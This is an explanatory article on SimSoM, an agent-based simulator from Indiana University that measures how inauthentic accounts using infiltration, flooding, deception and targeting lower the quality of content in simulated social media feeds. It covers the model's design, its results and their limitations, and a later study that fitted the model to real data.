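# SimSoM: Indiana University's model of how inauthentic accounts degrade social media

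## How the simulated platform works

SimSoM, short for Simulator of Social Media, is a computer program that imitates a social media platform so that researchers can measure how much inauthentic accounts lower the quality of what other users see. An inauthentic account passes for an ordinary person, but an adversary runs it by hand, through software or both. Bao Tran Truong, Xiaodan Lou, Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer built SimSoM at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. They described it in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, published in the journal PNAS Nexus in June 2024, where they call such accounts bad actors.

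Measuring this on a real platform is hard. An experiment large enough to be useful would cost a great deal and expose people to harmful material without their consent. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) call experiments with harmful or illegal content ethically impermissible in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, a later study that uses an extended version of the same model. Researchers could instead observe real campaigns from outside, but platforms share little data, and the changes at Twitter (now X) made data scarcer. One result is that studies still disagree on whether disinformation campaigns can sway elections. Menczer treats that question as open in *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, an article for general readers, but argues that it is still vital to know which tactics a society is vulnerable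 to. A simulation lets researchers run experiments without harming anyone and inspect every feed.

SimSoM is an agent-based model. In this kind of model, the programmer writes rules for individual agents, runs many of them at once and observes the overall outcome, which no rule specifies. *SimSpark* (2025), a paper on another social media simulator, describes the method as autonomous agents interacting under predefined rules, and mentions Covasim, an agent-based model that projects the course of epidemics. In SimSoM, each agent is an account, and an "authentic agent" represents a real user.

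### The 2012 ancestor

Researchers had long used ideas from epidemiology to describe how a rumour spreads through a network, much as an infection does. Most of these models followed one infection at a time. In 2012 Lilian Weng, then a doctoral student at Indiana, worked with Flammini, Menczer and the physicist Alessandro Vespignani on a model in which new messages keep arriving and compete for limited attention. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), a review of spreading models, describes how it works. Each user has a screen that shows incoming memes and a memory that holds the memes the user has posted, and both have limited room. The longer posts stay, the more memes users can attend to and the less fierce the competition is.

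Indiana University's announcement of the work, *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), reports that the team analysed 120 million retweets from 12.5 million users. In the team's model, as in the data, a few memes spread widely and most died immediately, even though no meme was inherently better than another. When the team removed either the social network or the limit on attention, the results no longer fit the data. The model shows that competition for attention on a social network can produce hits and flops without differences in quality, though content may still matter a good deal in practice.

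In Weng's model, some posts go viral whatever their merit. This suggests that good information may not win by itself, and that an adversary can influence which posts spread without offering better ones. SimSoM keeps the crowded feed and the steady arrival of new messages from Weng's model. It adds messages that differ in quality and appeal, and adversaries who exploit the difference.

### The follower network

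SimSoM's map of who follows whom comes from a Twitter dataset that Dimitar Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer built for a study of partisanship and misinformation. They started from a 10% random sample of public tweets from June 2017 and selected users who had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one link to a source that fact-checkers label low-quality. They left out accounts that looked automated and counted only news sources whose political leaning they knew. Most users have a partisanship score from −1 (left) to +1 (right), which is the average leaning of the sources they shared, and a misinformation score, which is the fraction of their posts that link to low-credibility sources.

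Every account in the network belongs to someone who shared a fair amount of news and passed on a doubtful source at least once, so the network is not a representative sample of Twitter. The authors consider this an advantage, since a manipulator would look for an active and susceptible community.

The full network had 58,296 accounts and 10,632,023 follow links, as Truong and colleagues report in their audit, and the authors cut it down to speed up the simulations. They did this in two steps:

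1. They kept only the "94-core". To find it, one removes every account with fewer than 94 links to the others, then checks again, because each removal costs the survivors some links, and repeats this until everyone left has at least 94. That left 10,006 accounts.
2. The core of a network is more tightly knit than the whole, so the authors then deleted links at random until the average account had about as many connections as in the full network.

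The reduced network has 1,809,798 links, or about 180 friends (accounts that an agent follows) and 180 followers per account. It still has hubs, which are accounts with far more followers than most, and tight clusters, including two well-separated political camps. The links stay fixed while a simulation runs.

### What an agent does in its turn

When an agent acts, it posts a new message with probability 0.5 and otherwise reshares one from its feed. This even split matches the average ratio of new posts to reshares in English-language tweets. Either way, the message appears in the feeds of all the agent's followers, so a hub's messages reach many more feeds than those of an account with a dozen followers.

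The feed holds the 15 most recent distinct messages that the agent's friends have shared. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019) estimated that number from about ten million scrolling sessions in Tumblr's mobile app over two weeks in 2016, according to the supplement to the December 2023 revision of *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, the preprint of the same article. They counted how often a user scrolled at least 500 pixels and then stopped for a second or more, and they ended a session after half an hour without interaction. They also tried feeds of 1 to 128 messages and posting probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and called the results robust, although the runs in that supplement had no bad actors.

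An agent's feed has only fifteen places. If each of an average agent's 180 friends shared something once, up to 180 messages would arrive, and at least nine in ten of them would soon drop out of the feed. Messages therefore compete for places, as they do in Weng's model.

To choose a message for resharing, the agent draws one at random with unequal chances. The chance of message m is

P(m) = a·e·r for message m, divided by the sum of a·e·r over all the messages in the feed.

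Here a is the message's appeal, a fixed number between 0 and 1 for how attractive it is to reshare. Engagement, e, is the number of times that the agent's own friends have shared it, so it is a local count and not a platform-wide total. Recency, r, falls with the time t since the message first entered this agent's feed:

r(t) = exp(−0.4 t^0.4)

This curve is based on data about attention to online news that Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman published in 2007. It drops fast and then flattens. A message loses a third of its recency by age 1 and half by about age 4, but at age 10 it still has 37% left. Together, the three factors are a rough stand-in for a user's taste and a platform's ranking algorithm, though real algorithms are secret and much more complicated.

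A small case shows how the factors trade off. Suppose that the feed held only three messages:

| Message | Appeal a | Engagement e | Age t | Recency r | Weight a·e·r | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.670 | 0.268 | 66% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 25% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.366 | 0.037 | 9% |

The weights add up to about 0.405, and each message's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by that sum. A has twice the appeal and twice the engagement of B, the newest message. These factors multiply, so A's weight would be four times B's if the two were equally recent, but A is older, which reduces its weight by a third. B and C differ only in age. The agent reshares in only half of its turns, so the chance that it reshares A in any given turn is about 33%.

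If another friend shares C, its engagement rises to 2, which doubles its weight and raises its chance from 9% to about 17%. Its age still counts from the first arrival. If C instead had the maximum appeal of 1, with everything else in the table unchanged, its chance would be about 50%. Bad actors raise engagement by flooding a network and raise appeal by making their posts more attractive.

The resharing rule does not depend on quality. Authentic agents are meant to represent accounts that intend to consume and share good information, but in the model this intention affects only their original posts. They are equally likely to reshare an accurate message and a false one if the two have the same appeal, engagement and age.

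### Quality and appeal

Each new message gets two fixed numbers. One is quality, q, which covers objective and desirable properties such as the accuracy of a claim or the originality of an idea. The researchers call it naive to reduce these properties to one number.

Authentic agents in SimSoM typically post messages that are high in quality but low in appeal. The program draws the quality of each message from a distribution whose density is proportional to e^(10q), which rises steeply as q approaches 1. The mean quality is about 0.90, and fewer than one message in a hundred falls below 0.5. Appeal has a density of 5(1 − a)^4, which gives a mean of 1/6, and only about 3% of messages have an appeal above 0.5.

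The program draws the two numbers independently, so people are no more or less likely to want to share a good message than a bad one. This is a strong assumption, and the researchers checked it against data. They took 110,224 tweets from March 2020 that carried a coronavirus hashtag and a link to a news source. As a proxy for each tweet's quality, they used the source's score from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The rank correlation between these scores and retweet counts was −0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. That is weak enough to make independence a fair simplification, at least for news links in the first weeks of the pandemic.

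The researchers used the same tweets for the quality curve, fitting it to the NewsGuard scores. Nobody has a direct measurement of appeal, so they chose an exponent of 4 to make the simulated reshare counts realistic, with a few messages going viral and most getting little attention. This constrains the curve only loosely, since any exponent of 1 or more roughly reproduces the broad spread of reshares in the data, according to the preprint's supplement.

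### From feeds to a single number

All the results use one measure, average quality. At each time step, the program averages the quality of all messages in the authentic agents' feeds. With 10,006 agents and 15 places per feed, there are about 150,000 places in total. A message counts once for each feed it is in, whether or not the agent ever reshares it.

This average fluctuates from step to step as messages come and go, so the program smooths it by adding 80% of the previous running value to 20% of the new reading. When the running value changes by less than 0.01% from one step to the next, the researchers regard the system as having reached a steady state, stop the run and record the quality at that point. They run each setting ten times from different random starts and report the mean. A single run could be misleading because a handful of viral messages can fill a large share of the feeds,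 and which messages go viral depends partly on chance.

In the manipulation experiments, SimSoM adds a smaller network of bad actors to the 10,006 real accounts, and some of the real accounts follow them. Everything a bad actor posts has quality 0. Relative quality is the average quality divided by its value in the same network without bad actors. A value of 1 means no damage, and 0.5 means that the average quality in real users' feeds has fallen by half.

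Agents reshare without regard to quality, so messages that started with real users should average about 0.90 in quality however they spread. Messages from bad actors all have a quality of 0. A relative quality of 0.5 therefore means that posts from bad actors make up about half of real users' feeds. SimSoM measures this crowding out, but it does not model whether anybody believes the posts.

### The public code

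The researchers have put the code and data on GitHub. The repository, *SimSoM*, contains the model as a Python package, a notebook with a minimal example, the results behind the article's figures and the scripts for the full experiments. One script rebuilds the follower network from two files in the earlier Twitter dataset: an anonymised list of who follows whom and a table of each user's partisanship and misinformation scores. To rerun an experiment or test how a different setting affects quality, users write a configuration file with the parameters and start the matching workflow, such as the one that compares the real network with shuffled versions of it. The full set of runs takes a lot of memory and processor time, so the researchers recommend a computing cluster.

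Later studies changed parts of the model. For their audit of takedown delays, Truong and colleagues gave accounts unequal activity levels, with many quiet users and a few hyperactive ones, and added a platform that deletes illegal posts after a delay. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) refitted the model to 819,952 posts and retweets by 74,234 users in the Italian Twitter debate about COVID-19 vaccines, to test the effects of banning accounts. They describe the original SimSoM as having a power-law distribution of activity, with a few very busy accounts and many quiet ones, and a uniform distribution of quality. That description doesn't match the 2024 article, in which all authentic agents follow the same posting rule and their messages tend to be near the top of the quality scale.

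## What infiltration, deception, flooding and targeting do

Truong and colleagues add a network of about 500 bad actors to the simulation, equal to 5% of the number of authentic accounts. They base the 5% on a rough estimate of how common bots are on Twitter. They note that the true figure is very hard to estimate because there are many types of inauthentic account.

The program builds the bad actors' network one account at a time, starting from four accounts that all follow one another. Each new account follows three other bad actors. It picks the first at random, then picks each of the other two either from the first account's friends or at random again, with equal probability. This produces hubs and tight clusters like those in real networks. In the December 2023 preprint, Truong and colleagues explain that they link the bad actors because inauthentic accounts follow each other to amplify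 low-quality content. Bad actors follow no authentic agents, so they never reshare good messages.

### Infiltration, deception and flooding

Infiltration, written γ, is the probability that an authentic agent follows a given bad actor. At γ = 0, the bad actors have no authentic followers and do no harm. At γ = 1, every authentic agent follows all 500 bad actors. Menczer explains that fake accounts on real platforms gain followers by interacting believably with people in the community they want to enter. Some impersonate news outlets, and others join "follow trains", in which many accounts arrange to follow one another.

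Deception, φ, is the probability that a bad actor's message has the maximum appeal of 1. Otherwise, the program draws the message's appeal from the distribution it uses for authentic messages, which has a mean of 1/6. At φ = 1, every message from a bad actor is six times as appealing as the average authentic one. These maximum-appeal messages correspond to novel or emotional stories in the real world.

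Flooding, θ, is the number of times a bad actor shares a message. A feed lists each message only once, so extra copies take up no more space, but they raise the message's engagement count. Menczer's team has found accounts that post tens or hundreds of thousands of times in a day, and campaigns whose accounts "like" and "unlike" the same post hundreds of times. SimSoM's flooding is more like the fake likes than the mass posting, because it makes a message look popular without adding new messages.

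The three-message feed from the previous section shows how these tactics affect a single choice. Suppose that message C, the oldest, came from a bad actor. With an appeal of 0.1 and one share, it has a 9% chance of being the one the agent reshares. Raising its appeal to 1 lifts the chance to about 50%, while keeping the appeal at 0.1 and sharing the message eight times lifts it to about 44%. With 64 shares, the chance would be 86% at an appeal of 0.1 and 98% at an appeal of 1. The gains shrink because the chance cannot exceed 100%, so a bad actor who already floods heavily gains little from more appealing content.

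Another difference is that a message's appeal is the same in every feed, while its engagement counts only shares by an agent's own friends. A bad actor's 64 shares therefore count only in the feeds of that bad actor's followers. If one follower reshares the message, the next group of agents sees a single share from that follower.

### How much quality falls

The researchers varied infiltration from 0.01% to 10%, deception from 0 to 1, and flooding from 1 (none) to 64. These are the results at the high end, as relative quality:

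| Infiltration γ | Flooding θ | Deception φ | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | below 0.5 |
| 1% | 64 | 0 | below 0.7 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | about 0.7 |
| 1% | 64 | 1 | below 0.7 |
| 10% | 64 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 64 | 1 | 0.3 |

At a relative quality of 0.3, bad actors' messages fill about 70% of a typical feed, or ten to eleven of its fifteen places. Menczer's article for general readers describes the same result as a reduction in quality "by 70%".

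The runs that test flooding and deception separately both include 1% infiltration, because bad actors without followers cannot affect anyone. Part of the quality loss in those runs therefore comes from infiltration, so flooding and deception each add less than the total loss of roughly 0.3. The article plots the quality at 1% infiltration alone but does not give the number in its text.

At 1% infiltration, combining flooding and deception does only slightly more damage than using one of them. The combination matters more at 10%, where relative quality is 0.4 with either tactic alone and 0.3 with both. The effect of flooding seems to level off well before a flooding level of 64. The preprint tested levels only up to 32 and reported the same rounded results, though it worded the definition of flooding slightly differently.

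### What 10% infiltration means

An infiltration of 1% or 10% sounds small. But it is a probability for each pair of accounts, and there are about 500 bad actors for each agent to follow. The article does not work out what this means for a typical agent, but simple arithmetic gives the following:

| Infiltration γ | Bad actors that an average agent follows | Share of all accounts it follows | Agents that follow at least one bad actor | Authentic followers per bad actor |
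|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.03% | 5% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.3% | 39% | 10 |
| 1% | 5 | 2.7% | over 99% | 100 |
| 10% | 50 | 22% | practically all | 1,000 |

The fourth column is calculated from the chance that an agent follows no bad actors. At 1% infiltration, an agent has a 99% chance of not following any particular bad actor. The chance of following none of the 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so fewer than one agent in a hundred avoids them all.

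When average quality falls by more than half, nearly every authentic agent follows dozens of bad actors, and each bad actor has more than five times as many authentic followers as the average authentic agent has. An adversary would need about 500,000 follows from real users in a network where the real users have 1.8 million follow links among themselves. Truong and colleagues write that bad actors can do severe damage even if they win over "only a small fraction of the community" as followers. This is true of each bad actor individually, since at 10% infiltration one authentic agent in ten follows it, but it is misleading about the operation as a whole.

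Still, bad actors are only 22% of the accounts that an average agent follows, and their messages fill more than half of the feeds. Resharing explains part of this. Suppose that every account shares equally often and that agents pick messages from their feeds without favouring either side. Let x be the fraction of feed messages that started with bad actors. Of the shares that reach a feed, 22% come directly from bad actors. The other 78% come from authentic friends, who reshare half the time, and a fraction x of what they reshare started with bad actors. So

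x = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.36. Resharing by well-meaning users thus raises the bad actors' share of the feed from 22% to 36%, even when their posts are no more appealing than anyone else's.

The simulated loss is larger than this estimate, probably in part because agents differ in how many accounts they follow. At 10% infiltration, each agent follows about 50 bad actors, however many authentic accounts it follows. Bad actors are therefore half of the accounts followed by an agent with 50 authentic friends, and one in eleven for an agent with 500. SimSoM counts every agent's feed equally when it averages quality, so the feeds of agents with few authentic friends lower the average.

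### Can the tactics be ranked?

The researchers call infiltration the most harmful tactic, but they compare an infiltration of 10% with a flooding of 64 and a deception of 1, which are on different scales. Deception cannot go above 1, while infiltration could go up to 100% and the researchers simply stopped at 10%. If they had stopped at 1%, infiltration would have looked like the mildest of the three, because adding either flooding or deception at that level makes matters worse.

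An older version of the model also suggests that the effect of one tactic depends on the level of another. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found that quality dropped abruptly once infiltration passed about 1%, and that deception made little difference above that level. That version defined deception differently, and its authentic agents preferred to reshare high-quality messages, so the threshold does not apply to the 2024 model.

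The ranking also leaves out how difficult or expensive each tactic is. Going from 1% to 10% infiltration takes about 450,000 more follows by real people, while going from one share per message to 64 takes a short script. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence tested commercial manipulation services and found that they remain cheap and easy to obtain. Most platforms did little to remove the purchased activity, although X took down about half of the fake accounts and interactions that the experiment identified. Purchased interactions can make a post look popular, as flooding does. Infiltration is harder to buy because it requires real users to follow the fake accounts. An adversary with a fixed budget might therefore do more damage with flooding, but the published results are not enough to tell.

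Flooding and deception both depend on infiltration. They make people more likely to reshare a message that has already reached their feeds, and at zero infiltration no message from a bad actor gets there. Their effects also have limits, as the three-message example shows. More infiltration keeps bringing more bad messages into more feeds, so if followers cost nothing, an adversary should want as many as possible.

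Truong and colleagues point out that adding bad actors has the same effect on quality in the model as raising infiltration. At 1% infiltration, 5,000 bad actors would have about 100 authentic followers each, and an average agent would follow 50 of them. An average agent would also follow 50 bad actors if there were only 500, with about 1,000 followers each. The finding about infiltration is therefore about the total number of follows bad actors receive, which can come from many obscure accounts or a few popular ones.

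### Why hubs make the network vulnerable

To find out whether the follower network's hubs or its tight clusters make manipulation easier, the researchers ran the same attack, with 1% infiltration and no flooding or deception, on the original network and on three shuffled copies:

- One copy kept the number of links each account had but broke up the clusters.
- Another moved links around within each cluster, which kept the clusters and removed the hubs.
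- The last rewired every link at random and destroyed both.

Clusters made no significant difference to relative quality, which the researchers attribute to their assumption that agents in every cluster are equally likely to follow bad actors. Relative quality was significantly lower in networks with hubs, with or without clusters (p < 0.001 in both comparisons). These p-values mean that the gap is unlikely to be due to the random starts, but they don't measure its size.

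This happens because good messages are spread unevenly. In this network, accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others (the rank correlation is 0.9). These hubs therefore receive many good messages, which compete for the fifteen places in each feed and quickly push each other out. Accounts that follow few others receive far fewer good messages. Bad actors' messages arrive evenly, because each agent is equally likely to follow a bad actor, and they face little competition in the quieter feeds. If links were spread evenly, fewer good messages would be lost in crowded feeds.

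### Targeting particular users

In the simulations described so far, bad actors gain followers at random. A real adversary might instead seek out influential people, whose reshares reach large audiences, or people who already share misinformation. Follower counts are public, and a fake account can easily mention, follow or retweet someone with many followers.

SimSoM models this without changing the total number of follows. Each bad actor still has the same number of authentic followers on average, but an agent's chance of being among them is proportional to one of its features. The researchers tried five:

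- the number of followers it has (the "hubs" tactic)
- how much of what it shares comes from low-credibility sources
- how partisan it is, on either side
- how far it leans left
- how far it leans right

If bad actors target hubs at 10% infiltration, an agent with 540 followers, three times the average, would follow roughly 150 bad actors, while an agent with 18 followers would follow about five.

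Average quality was significantly higher when inauthentic accounts targeted hubs than when they followed users at random. The same was true when they targeted habitual sharers of misinformation, users on the left or users on the right (p < 0.0001). The article reports no such difference for targeting strong partisans of both sides at once.

This is surprising, since a hub can spread a message much further than an ordinary account. It happens because a feed has only fifteen places. Once bad actors' messages fill a hub's feed, further ones only displace each other, and each has a smaller chance of being reshared by the hub. Meanwhile, most other accounts follow few bad actors and see mostly good messages. The same crowding makes hubs a weakness under random infiltration, when good messages displace each other. In 2019, Lou and colleagues had also found that low-quality messages spread uniformly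 when accounts followed bad actors at random, but concentrated in the feeds of accounts with many followers when bad actors targeted hubs.

Political targeting fails to spread harm widely for a similar reason. Accounts on one side mostly connect to each other, so the bad messages circulate and go stale there, and few reach the other side.

The people whom bad actors target do fare worse than they would under random following. Truong and colleagues say that targeting backfires if the aim is to spread bad content across the whole community. But for an adversary who wants to reach one party's voters, average quality over all users is a poor measure of success.

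The comparison also depends on the size of the operation. The researchers ran it at 10% infiltration because they saw significant effects only when infiltration was high. In the 2019 version, which used synthetic networks of 1,000 accounts, targeting hubs did slightly more harm than random following when infiltration was low. The difference was clearest when agents mostly reshared and rarely posted anything new, and it nearly vanished when three-quarters of their actions were new posts. Above 1% infiltration, targeting hubs did less harm than random following. A small operation that can win only a few followers may therefore still do best by seeking influential ones. The 2024 article leaves the case of an attacker with limited resources to future work.

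### How far single messages travel

Average quality describes the messages in feeds at a given moment, but SimSoM can also trace a single message from account to account as two kinds of tree. A reshare cascade starts with the account that posted the message and adds each account that reshared it. An exposure cascade contains the accounts that saw the message, whether or not they reshared it. The model counts a message as seen if it is in an account's feed when that account takes its turn. Researchers can usually reconstruct how a message was reshared from platform data, but they rarely get data on who saw it.

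Bad actors' messages formed larger reshare cascades when they were more appealing, but high infiltration increased cascade size the most. The runs for appeal and flooding used only 0.1% infiltration, so the earlier caution about comparing effects on different scales also applies here. The finding is relevant to a dispute about why false news goes viral, in which novelty is one proposed cause.

Exposure cascades were roughly ten times as large as reshare cascades. Someone who counted only reshares would therefore miss about nine-tenths of the audience. But the ratio changes as a message spreads. For cascades of between 10 and 1,000 reshares, the number of exposures grew in proportion to the number of reshares raised to a power ν:

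exposures ∝ reshares^ν, with ν = 0.80 for low-quality messages and 0.56 for high-quality ones.

Both powers are below 1, so exposures grow more slowly than reshares. One likely reason is that later resharers often have followers who have already seen the message. When reshares grow tenfold, exposures grow about 6.3-fold for a bad actor's message and 3.6-fold for an authentic one. Over the whole range from 10 to 1,000 reshares, exposures grow about 40-fold and 13-fold, respectively.

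Truong and colleagues infer that each extra reshare brings more new views to a bad actor's message than to an authentic one. The exponents alone show only that the audience for the bad actor's message grows by a larger percentage for the same percentage increase in reshares. Which message has more viewers at a given number of reshares also depends on where the two curves start.

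## How far the results can be trusted

### What survived the revisions

The researchers have revised SimSoM several times since 2019, and a finding that holds in every version is less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice. The 2019 version, by Lou and colleagues, differed considerably from the later ones. They generated the network of human users by computer and had each user follow only three others. They added one bot for every ten humans, twice the later proportion, and three-quarters of an agent's actions were new posts. Agents chose which messages to reshare by a number called fitness, regardless of engagement or recency. For a human's message, fitness equaled quality, so agents tended to reshare the better posts. Bots' messages had zero quality, and a higher deception setting raised their typical fitness while lowering that of human messages.

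Infiltration was the dominant tactic in that version too, and it remained so when the researchers varied the network's size from 1,000 to 10,000 accounts, removed its clustering, or made sure every account had at least one follower. Later changes were smaller. In the December 2023 preprint, Truong and colleagues plotted reshare cascades from single runs. For the journal version, they used ten runs and switched to a significance test that does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. The main results stayed the same.

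Lou and colleagues reported a sharp drop in quality near 1% infiltration, which probably reflects their sparse network. By default they simulated 10,000 humans and 1,000 bots, so at 1% infiltration a human followed about ten bots and only three other humans. In their smaller networks, with 1,000 humans and 100 bots, a human followed one bot for every three humans at that level. In the 2024 network, bad actors make up a similar share of an agent's friends only at 10% infiltration, where quality also falls steeply. The two versions may therefore agree better than they appear to when compared by infiltration percentage, but 1% is not a reliable danger level for real platforms.

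The model's history includes a retracted paper. In 2017 Xiaoyan Qiu, Flammini, Menczer and two colleagues published *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* in Nature Human Behaviour, concluding that when users have limited attention, low-quality information is as likely to go viral as high-quality information. They retracted the paper in 2019 because they had drawn one figure from the wrong data. With the right data, low-quality messages did not become popular in their model, although the other results stood.

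The retraction matters for SimSoM because it withdrew the claim that crowded feeds alone can explain viral falsehoods, even among users who prefer quality. In SimSoM, falsehoods go viral instead because users ignore quality when they reshare and adversaries post only rubbish. The 2019 version still cited the retracted paper, alongside its retraction notice, on how feed length and posting rate affect the link between quality and popularity, but the 2024 article does not cite it.

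### The dispute over novelty

In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported in Science that false news spread further on Twitter than true news. They attributed this to people rather than bots, and suggested that people may share false news because it is more novel. In SimSoM, however, infiltration enlarged bad actors' cascades more than appeal did.

Truong and colleagues wrote in the 2023 preprint that this "appears to be at odds" with the novelty hypothesis, and suggested two ways to reconcile the results. One is that several causes can operate together. The other is that Twitter's data do not show the path a message takes from account to account. Suppose that a bot reshares a person's false post, and 50 people who see it through the bot reshare it too. In the data, those 50 reshares look like direct responses to the original author. Deleting the bot would therefore remove only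 one reshare, which would make the influence of bots look smaller than it was.

The journal article is less consistent about the effect of appeal. Truong and colleagues write in the results section that appeal enlarges cascades of low-quality messages, in line with the novelty hypothesis. In the discussion, they write that appeal plays a lesser role than other tactics and that novelty may not be the main reason fake news goes viral.

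The simulations are weak grounds for that doubt. They show what infiltration can do at settings the researchers chose, but how much it did on Twitter depends on how many people followed real bad actors, which SimSoM takes as an input. The model also has no real equivalent of the behaviour Vosoughi and his co-authors had in mind, where an ordinary user starts a false story and others share it because it is surprising. SimSoM's ordinary users almost never post anything of low quality.

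Truong and colleagues also say that the model's predictions agree with observations on Twitter. But the two studies they cite reached different results, partly because they defined false news differently. One found that low-credibility content spread about as virally as reliable content, and the other found that false news spread more virally. SimSoM can produce either pattern, depending on how much infiltration and deception the user sets, so agreement with one does little to confirm the model. Many other mechanisms could produce large cascades. The model's predictions about exposure would be a better test, because the researchers did not tune the model to fit them, but checking them would require platform data on who saw each post.

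### What the model leaves out

The follower network dates from 2017 and does not change during a run. Truong and colleagues argue that hubs, clusters and political sorting have appeared consistently over the years and across platforms, and that people are slow to unfollow accounts. This is a fair defence of using an old network to study how messages spread, but it does not cover infiltration, because inauthentic accounts on a real platform have to win their followers. SimSoM starts with those followers in place, so it cannot show how long an adversary would need to gain them or which methods work.

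Koley and Digrajkar (2025) built a simulator in which the network does change, as posting, following and a recommendation algorithm influence one another. They set its parameters with data from Mastodon and checked it against Bluesky, where its errors on measures of network structure were 4–6%. When they switched on recommendations at step 10 instead of step 40, transitivity (how often two accounts connected to the same account are also connected to each other) was 10% lower. A change of that kind might not matter much for SimSoM's results, since clusters made no significant difference to relative quality there. Hubs did make a difference, so an algorithm that concentrated followers on a few accounts could matter more. However, Koley and Digrajkar used only 100 agents in their main comparisons, and they studied recommendations, not manipulation.

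A second simplification is that every authentic agent uses the same resharing rule. In the preprint, Truong and colleagues listed this as the first limitation, noting for example that conservative users in the United States are more likely to share low-credibility content. In the journal article, they refer more generally to complex cognitive processes and mention large language models as a possible way to simulate more realistic users. Their general defence is that a simple model applies to more platforms, and that this one balances realism and generality reasonably well.

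SimSoM applies the same resharing rule to every agent, which weakens one of the targeting results in particular. When bad actors target habitual sharers of misinformation, those sharers become more likely to follow the bad actors, but no more likely than other agents to reshare their posts. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the sharers' position in the network but not of their susceptibility, which is the main reason to target them. If they reshared false posts more readily, targeting them might do more damage than it does in SimSoM.

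The third simplification is that SimSoM uses "simple contagion", in which each exposure to a message has the same effect. In "complex contagion", people act only after several contacts have done so, as they might before joining a protest or adopting an unusual belief. Truong and colleagues cite earlier models, theory and data that support simple contagion, but accept that some harmful content may spread through complex contagion, citing among other studies a 2017 experiment that used Twitter bots to spread information.

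If complex contagion were common, an adversary who targeted a community could do better than SimSoM predicts. Followers concentrated in one tight group would see a message from several friends and might then pass it on, while followers scattered at random would often see it from only one source. Clusters might therefore make the network more vulnerable. At 10% infiltration the difference might be small, because each agent already follows about 50 bad actors.

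The most serious gap for today's platforms is that SimSoM fills feeds only with posts from followed accounts. Twitter said in 2023 that about half of the posts in its main feed came from accounts the user did not follow. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that platforms increasingly recommend such posts and that this could affect the tactics differently. They leave the question of how vulnerable different ranking algorithms are to future work.

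A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that nobody follows any bad actor, but that half of each feed consists of recommended posts and a fraction y of those come from bad actors. Friends supply the other half of the feed. Half of what friends share is new and authentic, and the rest comes from their own feeds. If x is the bad actors' share of the whole feed, then

x = 0.5 × y + 0.5 × 0.5 × x,

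which gives x = 2y/3. If one recommended post in five came from a bad actor, bad actors would fill about 13% of every feed with no followers at all.

Recommendation algorithms choose posts partly by how much engagement they attract, so fake likes and appealing content could get posts into strangers' feeds without infiltration. Recommendations would therefore weaken the rule that flooding and deception depend on infiltration. SimSoM's finding that infiltration matters most is most reliable for platforms, or parts of platforms, where people mainly see posts from accounts they follow.

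### A version fitted to real data

Verdolotti and colleagues criticise existing simulators for relying on stylised settings and say that researchers rarely check the simulators against the results of real interventions. Their own version of SimSoM, fitted to the Italian debate about COVID-19 vaccines, replaces several of these settings. In it, 18% of users post mostly low-quality content and 82% post mostly high-quality content. Users whose content is of very low or very high quality also prefer to reshare similar content, and feeds mix friends' posts with trending posts from strangers.

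The researchers ran the simulation 50 times and compared it with 306 days of Twitter data. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequally activity is spread among users, from 0 for perfect equality towards 1 for extreme inequality.

| Measure | Real data | Simulation (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are new posts | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Distinct items reshared, as a ratio | 0.122 | 0.113 |
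| Gini coefficient of activity | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Actions by the median user | 1 | 3 |
| Actions that 90% of users do not exceed | 14 | 21 |
| Median delay before a post's first reshare | 6 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The overall mix of activity fits well, partly because the researchers chose the settings to reproduce it. The typical simulated user is too active. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the real data, which include only posts that matched certain keywords, while the simulation records everything. The long delay comes from the way the program schedules agents in sequence. The simulation also has no news events, so it missed surges such as the one after Italy suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021.

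Their next test is more informative. They used four methods to rank the users who spread the most low-quality content, then deleted the top-ranked users one by one from the real and simulated data. The remaining low-quality resharing fell along similar curves in both. In the real data, the worst five spreaders accounted for about 65% of low-quality reshares one day after a chosen date and about 40% after 120 days, and the simulation showed a similar decline. The researchers had not specified in advance which simulated users would become top spreaders, so these similarities support the model's account of how influence becomes concentrated.

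They then compared two ways of estimating what a ban would achieve. In the static method, they ran the simulation to the end, then deleted what the five banned users had done since day 186. In the dynamic method, they banned the same number of users on day 186 and continued the simulation without them. They repeated this on 30 networks of 50,000 accounts.

The best ranking method, the TASH-Index, gives more weight to recent activity. With this method, the static estimate predicted a drop of 7.5 percentage points in the low-quality share of daily activity, but the dynamic runs showed a drop of only 5.9. The reactions of the remaining users reduced the expected benefit by about 21%. For the second-best method, a machine-learning classifier, they reduced it by about 12%, which was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050). The other two methods barely reduced low-quality content under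 either approach. Verdolotti and colleagues suggest that when the top spreaders disappear, other users fill their feeds with low-quality posts from elsewhere and reshare them.

This mechanism is plausible, and it follows from a feed with limited space. But the researchers did not check it against a real ban. For the "real" side of their removal test, they deleted five users from an old dataset, and the platform never removed those users as part of the study. Their validation therefore falls short of the standard their own criticism implies. The researchers are also not wholly independent of SimSoM's creators, because the same Swiss grant supported both projects and members of the two teams wrote the audit of takedown delays together.

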